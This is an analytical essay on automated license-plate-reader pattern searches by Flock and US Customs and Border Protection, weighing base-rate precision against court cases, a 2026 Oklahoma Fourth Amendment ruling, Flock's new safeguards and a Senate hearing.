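Police in Westchester County, New York, stopped David Zayas in March 2022 as he drove through Scarsdale. According to a Forbes report that Schneier quoted in his post on the county's cameras, software had searched 1.6 billion plate records from the previous two years and flagged Zayas's journeys as typical of a drug trafficker. Prosecutors said his car had made nine trips from Massachusetts to New York between October 2020 and August 2021, on routes that traffickers use and with conspicuously short stays. Police found 112 grams of crack cocaine, a semiautomatic pistol and $34,000 in cash in the car.

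Zayas's lawyer, Ben Gold, called the system dragnet surveillance and contested the evidence it had produced. Zayas pleaded guilty to a trafficking charge about a year after the stop, so no jury heard how the software worked. The last of the nine trips took place about seven months before the stop, so some other event, as yet unexplained, may have prompted police to stop him that day.

The 1.6 billion records are readings, about 100 weeks' worth at the county's usual rate. The published accounts don't give the number of vehicles, but it must be far smaller. If the average vehicle left 100 readings, there were 16 million vehicles, and if it left 1,000, there were 1.6 million. If the software had flagged one vehicle in every 10,000, Zayas would have been one of between 160 and 1,600 flagged drivers. That flag rate is hypothetical because the accounts don't mention any other flagged drivers or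 what police found in their cars.

Zayas's arrest is weak evidence that the software works well, because his case became public because the search succeeded. A system with 8% precision that led to 1,000 stops would produce about 80 arrests like his, and a lawyer reading any one of those files would see the same impressive match between the pattern and the drugs. If an auditor had instead drawn one flag at random and police had found a trafficker, that would be good evidence that the system worked well, since the result would be ten times as likely at 80% precision as at 8%.

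Criminal procedure affects which searches reach court. A defendant can ask a judge to bar prosecutors from using evidence, but a driver with nothing in the car has no evidence to exclude. Criminal cases about travel records therefore come almost entirely from successful searches, while civil suits such as Schott's usually come from failed ones. Because of this selection, the two finds in these three cases do not suggest a hit rate of 67%.

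If the prosecutors' account is right, the arrest shows that a travel pattern can lead police to a trafficker. The ACLU does not claim otherwise. The arrest also shows how little such a pattern needs to contain. Nine trips in ten months is fewer than many people make to visit their parents, so the routes and short stays must have been the main reasons the travel looked suspicious.

### The Oklahoma ruling

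In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy sheriff, was watching traffic when a rental car with California plates went by. He followed it and searched Flock's database for its plate, which returned 50 sightings in several states over about a month. After stopping the driver, Melisa Kyle, he searched Flock again, questioned her about where she had been and then searched the car. According to *Flock Around and Find Out* (Moore, 2026), the case involved 91 pounds of methamphetamine. On 1 October federal district judge Sara Hill ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence.

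Accounts differ on whether Alaniz saw a traffic violation before he searched for the plate. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) says that he noticed an unsignalled lane change and then ran the search. Other reports, which are better supported, say he searched before any violation. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes Hill as finding that, at the time of the queries, "all Alaniz knew was that the vehicle had a California license plate". Alaniz had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the queries. Under *Vasquez*, which binds federal courts in Oklahoma, a California plate could not have given him reasonable suspicion.

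Hill held that looking up a month of someone's movements is itself a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures, and that Alaniz needed a warrant for it. Her ruling did not depend on how suspicious the car was. She relied on two Supreme Court decisions about mobile-phone location records, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Older rulings had treated movements on public roads as something anyone could observe. Hill answered that phones also move through public places, and that the problem arises when police can passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and consult the record whenever they like. She accepted that plate readers track people less closely than phones do.

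On this reasoning, the search would have been unlawful no matter how many of the drivers Alaniz looked up were carrying drugs. The ruling therefore does not support the ACLU's statistical claim, although it supports the organisation's wider objection to storing travel records. The 91 pounds are also weak evidence against the claim, because the reports do not include the number of other cars from distant states that Alaniz had looked up without finding anything.

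Hill's decision binds no other court, and most judges have ruled the other way. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* describes an earlier case in which Flock's database held only three photographs of the defendant's car from a 30-day period, and the court found no search. A federal judge in California ruled in September 2026 that querying Flock is not a search at all. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that, the day after Hill's decision, another California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. A suit against Norfolk, Virginia, also failed and is now on appeal. As of 7 October, according to Smalley, the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal Hill's ruling.

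A pattern flag should produce fewer false positives with 50 sightings than with three photographs, but the larger record also looks more like the continuous tracking that troubled Hill. A system that collects few enough readings to avoid counting as a search may therefore not collect enough to be accurate.

Police could not easily solve this by getting a warrant, which requires them to show probable cause and specify what they want to search. Alaniz could at least have named a car. In a pattern search, police go through everyone's records to find out which car to name, usually without prior evidence against any particular driver. Hill did not have to decide whether such a search is lawful. If higher courts adopt her reasoning and extend it to these searches, police could have to stop using broad pattern flags, even where most of them are right.

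## How police agencies and Flock have answered

Nobody seems to have answered the statistical claim in Stanley's October post. Flock did not immediately respond to Gil's request for comment, and Greenwood reported only that Newsweek had contacted the company. The FBI, CBP and police associations do not appear to have replied publicly either. Greenwood quoted a 2024 Justice Department report for an official view. It called plate recognition "an increasingly common practice", but it predates Multi-State Insights.

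Flock has continued to talk about its cameras in general. In November, *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras* (2026) reported that the company expected an onslaught of state bills in 2027 and agreed that more guardrails were needed. Flock and the police gave their fullest answers before the October post, in response to wider complaints about privacy, misuse and misread plates.

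### Customs and Border Protection

CBP told the Associated Press that its plate readers help identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework," federal law, and the Constitution govern them. It declined to describe particular uses, citing national security.

CBP was more specific in a budget request for 2024, where it told Congress that one of its systems compares plates with hotlists to help identify "travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". In a federal court filing in California, a Border Patrol agent said he had singled out a Nissan Altima near San Diego while analysing vehicles with suspicious travel patterns. So the agency does not deny looking for patterns. It may be right that some of them indicate illegal activity, but most of the flagged drivers could still be innocent.

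CBP has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. When the Associated Press asked for records in Texas, the agency objected that releasing them would help people "avoid detection". A smuggler who knew that returning from the border within a day triggered a flag could stay two nights. But this is a reason to hide the rules and the camera sites, not the totals. A smuggler could not plan a route from yearly totals such as 50,000 vehicles flagged, 5,000 of those stopped, and contraband found in 400 (invented figures).

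The policy framework doesn't answer the base-rate argument. Its rules about proper purposes can stop an agent from looking up his ex-wife, but an agent who sincerely hopes to catch smugglers has a proper purpose no matter how many innocent drivers he has stopped.

Another possible defence is deterrence. Sheriff Mark Dannels of Cochise County, Arizona, told the Associated Press that working with the Border Patrol, using federal grants that have paid for plate readers and overtime, put "deterrence behind" the message not to come. A hit rate would not count any smuggler who gave up, so it would understate the benefit. But Dannels was talking about border enforcement as a whole. The Border Patrol has also worked to keep its plate readers secret, which limits how much they can deter anyone.

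Police can also say that they stop only drivers who have broken a traffic rule. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, said in a deposition that under the Texas code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Almost every driver meets that condition, so it removes innocent and guilty drivers from the flagged group at about the same rate, and precision barely changes.

### "A lead, not a conclusion"

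Flock's most developed answer concerns the officer's role. Responding to the wrongful stop of a motoring journalist, chief executive Garrett Langley wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that "an alert is a lead, not a conclusion". He said that an officer visually confirms the plate and checks that the stop complies with the law and the agency's policy before acting, and that no stop should rest on an unverified alert alone.

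That addresses misread plates well but helps much less with pattern flags, which can match the right car even when its driver is innocent.

Langley's principle would still prevent many bad stops if police applied it strictly to pattern flags. A detective can follow up a lead at a desk, and most leads should probably end there. But officers could get around the principle with pretextual stops. Once an officer has seen a car drift out of its lane, the alert is officially no longer the only basis for the stop.

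Langley also says that Flock's safeguards leave fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Since Roseville's audit found that 71% of its alerts were misreads, the figure may mostly measure how rarely officers report errors. It also wouldn't capture false positives from pattern flags, because an officer who searches a salesman's car and finds nothing illegal has no plate error to report.

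### What Flock told Oshkosh

When the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, was considering a contract with Flock in April 2026, a member asked whether the system made heat maps of where a vehicle had been. According to the ACLU's account in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026), the council approved the contract after Flock's chief information security officer said that the system did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement", then learned the next morning that the answer was wrong and revoked its approval that day.

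Flock later acknowledged that its system does produce a heat map showing where cameras have photographed a vehicle over a period of up to a month. It called the matter "one small misconception" and "a minor nuance", and complained that it had not had a chance to explain. The map does show scattered sightings rather than a continuous track, and of a car rather than a person. But these differences do not justify the original answer, because the council member had asked about a vehicle's movements over time.

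A person viewing the map decides whether the sightings look suspicious, so the map isn't a pattern flag either. It resembles the map Grace Knowles described. That is slight evidence that the officer who stopped her was using Flock, though other vendors' maps may look similar.

The Oshkosh case matters more for judging how far to rely on Flock's descriptions of its own products. Marlow and Stanley, who are campaigning against the company, call its answer there a lie, but the executive who gave it may have been badly briefed. They also describe a dispute in Loveland, Colorado, where Flock told the police chief that federal agencies no longer had access to the town's cameras. Flock later had to admit to pilot projects with CBP and the Department of Homeland Security, and Langley conceded that the company had "communicated poorly". Flock told the Associated Press that agencies in those pilots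 could search for vehicles wanted in connection with a crime, which would be ordinary investigation. It declined to discuss the type or volume of data it had shared, so outsiders cannot check that account.

### The safeguards of August 2026

On 13 August, Langley announced changes that Fortune (2026) said were meant to calm privacy concerns and address documented abuse by some members of law enforcement. Most of the measures are therefore aimed at officers who misuse the system, while the base-rate argument is about officers who use it as intended.

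Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Langley wrote that it did so because more than 90% of searches made without a full plate take place within a week. With only seven days of readings, software could not find a pattern that takes months to appear. David Zayas made the nine trips that prosecutors described over about ten months, so a seven-day record would rarely have contained more than one of them.

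Looking for shorter patterns could raise or lower precision. Suppose the shorter record halves the invented system's sensitivity to 45%. If the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, because few innocent drivers make two odd trips in one week, precision rises from 8% to about 18%. If it falls only to 0.8%, precision drops to about 5%. In both cases, the software would flag fewer innocent drivers but miss more couriers.

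The new default may not reach many existing cameras, because current customers keep their retention periods and every community can still choose its own. Marlow (2026), in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, replied for the ACLU on the day of the announcement. He would prefer 48 hours but said a week might be a step in the right direction. His main worry was Evidence Mode, a new feature that lets detectives keep data for an active investigation beyond the seven days. He thought the change could be good if the feature preserves only the readings that police judge to be evidence. But if it preserves everything a search covers, one broad pattern search could save the travel records of thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

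Two other measures could raise precision indirectly by limiting what officers search for. By the end of 2026, Flock will require a case code for every police search except in emergencies, when an administrator must review the search afterwards. If the code had to belong to a crime reported before the search, the rule would end most speculative pattern searches, and the remaining searches would match far fewer innocent drivers. Langley's description doesn't include that condition, so an officer could presumably open one drug-interdiction case in January and search under its number all year.

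The other measure lets a city choose the offences for which outside agencies may search its cameras. A city could allow searches only for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime, which would rule out a general search for couriers if officers gave their reasons honestly. Marlow says Flock tried something similar in June 2025, with a tool meant to block impermissible searches, but officers found that they could enter "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which in Marlow's view just gave officers a list of acceptable answers. As announced, both measures apply to searches, and Langley does not extend either to notices that the software sends unprompted.

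Flock will also make Audit Assistance compulsory by the end of the year. The tool only monitors use of the system, looking for abnormal activity by officers and referring it to an administrator. A new lockout will suspend an officer's access until someone has reviewed the case. More than a third of customers had already adopted the tool, and Langley says its reviews have been associated with the arrests of several officers. Marlow replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%.

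His objection concerns sensitivity, but a similar one applies to precision. Audit Assistance also flags suspicious patterns, but in officers' searches rather than drivers' movements. Most officers presumably don't stalk anyone, so unless the tool is very selective, many of those it flags will have done nothing wrong. Few people would object much, because an administrator can compare the search with a case file, and an innocent officer only loses some access temporarily. Police have no such file to explain an innocent driver's trip, and they may review the flag by stopping him at the roadside.

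An audit could find an officer who had repeatedly looked up his girlfriend's car, but a permitted search for cars that made quick trips to the border would pass even if every driver it returned was innocent. Flock's other measures have even less to do with precision. Multi-factor authentication and an outside security review protect the data from intruders. More than 1,500 agencies publish Flock's transparency portals. Langley's list of what the portals show includes an agency's policy, retention period, sharing partners and search activity, but not what officers found when they stopped someone.

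Critics doubted that even the record-keeping would work. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the changes "window dressing". Its lawyer Robert Frommer said its lawsuit against Norfolk had shown that understaffed auditors cannot review search records effectively. *Clocking Flock*, in the security trade magazine *Security Management*, also noted that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them.

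Flock Safety's *Independent Grand Jury Report Highlights Flock's Commitment to Responsible ALPR* (2026) reports that a civil grand jury in San Mateo County, California, found that the company had built in better compliance measures and strengthened its controls on data sharing. The jury was examining whether local agencies obeyed the laws and policies on plate readers, and an agency that obeys them all can still get mostly false positives from a pattern search.

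### The Senate hearing

Josh Hawley, chairman of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, invited the heads of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada to a hearing on Flock's network on 23 September 2026. All four declined, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Verkada said that its chief executive could not attend but that it was giving the subcommittee information. It added that it has no national network and that its customers can see only their own data. If so, a pattern search on a Verkada system covers far fewer innocent drivers than a national search, though it could flag just as high a share of them.

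Sheriff Ross Teeple of Pinal County, Arizona, is the only police officer on the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026). He had dropped Flock in early August, telling county leaders that Fourth Amendment concerns outweighed any benefits (Weiss, *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'*, 2026). In his testimony he accused Flock of "disinformation … and dishonesty" about its cameras (*Pinal County sheriff accuses Flock of ‘dishonesty’ about its cameras*, 2026).

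Yet two weeks after dropping the cameras, Teeple called them "instrumental" in finding a suspect in a hit-and-run that had injured a boy, according to *Pinal County sheriff* (Blasius, 2026). He could credit the cameras with helping to solve a known crime and still object to the system on constitutional grounds. Neither view depends on how often drivers are wrongly flagged for their travel patterns.

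The critics at the hearing had other priorities too. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, said that police had wrongly accused her of causing a fatal crash because of an image of her car taken far from the scene. Police were already investigating a crime in that case, so the accusation didn't come from a pattern flag. Marlow (2026), in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, warned the senators that AI had made it easy to generate "flimsy criminal suspicion". But he gave more weight to the chilling effect of surveillance, which could occur even if every pattern flag were correct. He described someone who stays away from Alcoholics Anonymous for fear that cameras will reveal the habit.

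Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that Hawley had already asked Flock for a list of any known or suspected misuse since 2021 and for files on the cameras' accuracy and security. If Flock refused, he could seek a subpoena with the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership. Even if Flock complied fully, the documents might not help assess the ACLU's claim, since files on how accurately cameras read plates need not include anything about whether the drivers were guilty.

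### Counting successes

Flock's main argument for its products is that they solve crimes. It says it supported a million investigations and incidents in 2025, which Langley's August post describes as "more than one million crimes solved annually". That is a stronger claim, because Flock can support an investigation that hasn't yet solved a crime, for example when a detective checks a car's whereabouts and rules it out. Langley also says that police and Flock detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars in July alone.

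In a survey, customers credited Flock with a part in many stolen-car recoveries, but this result is harder to interpret. Even if Flock played a part, police might have found some of those cars anyway, abandoned in a car park or on a side street. A comparison with recoveries before the cameras were installed, or with similar towns that have none, would show how much difference they made.

Flock and police associations also collect individual cases. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Flock launched the Solved Story Hub, a searchable map of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to locate suspects, recover vehicles and find missing people. In *SB 1516*, Magill and Harnden (2026), writing for Oregon's sheriffs and police chiefs, sent state senators a list of common uses for plate readers with selected success stories.

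A map of solved cases leaves out drivers whom police searched and released, so it can't be used to calculate precision, the share of flags that are correct. The ACLU's collection of innocent drivers can't be used to calculate it either.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million crimes a year that Flock counts as successes began with a pattern flag. At a precision of 80%, the software would also have flagged 2,500 innocent drivers, and at 8%, it would have flagged 115,000. Flock could publish the same success figure in either case, or even if none of the million crimes had begun with a pattern flag. That last possibility would be more surprising, because Flock advertises the product as a way to uncover trafficking.

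Critics could also misuse the figure. Marlow told the senators that Flock makes about 57 scans a month for every person in the country. At that rate, a million investigations a year is one for every 240,000 scans, which sounds dismal but isn't an error rate.

Most of the successes that Flock describes involve something police already knew: a stolen car's plate, a missing person's vehicle, or a reported crime. They are good evidence against removing the cameras altogether, which many of Flock's opponents want, but much weaker evidence for broad pattern flags. Roll Call describes a House bill by Raja Krishnamoorthi that would press states to ban plate readers except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people. Under such a ban, police would lose real investigations, including searches like the one for Teeple's hit-and-run suspect. But the ban would keep the two uses for which Langley gave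 July totals, while ending searches for suspicious travel.
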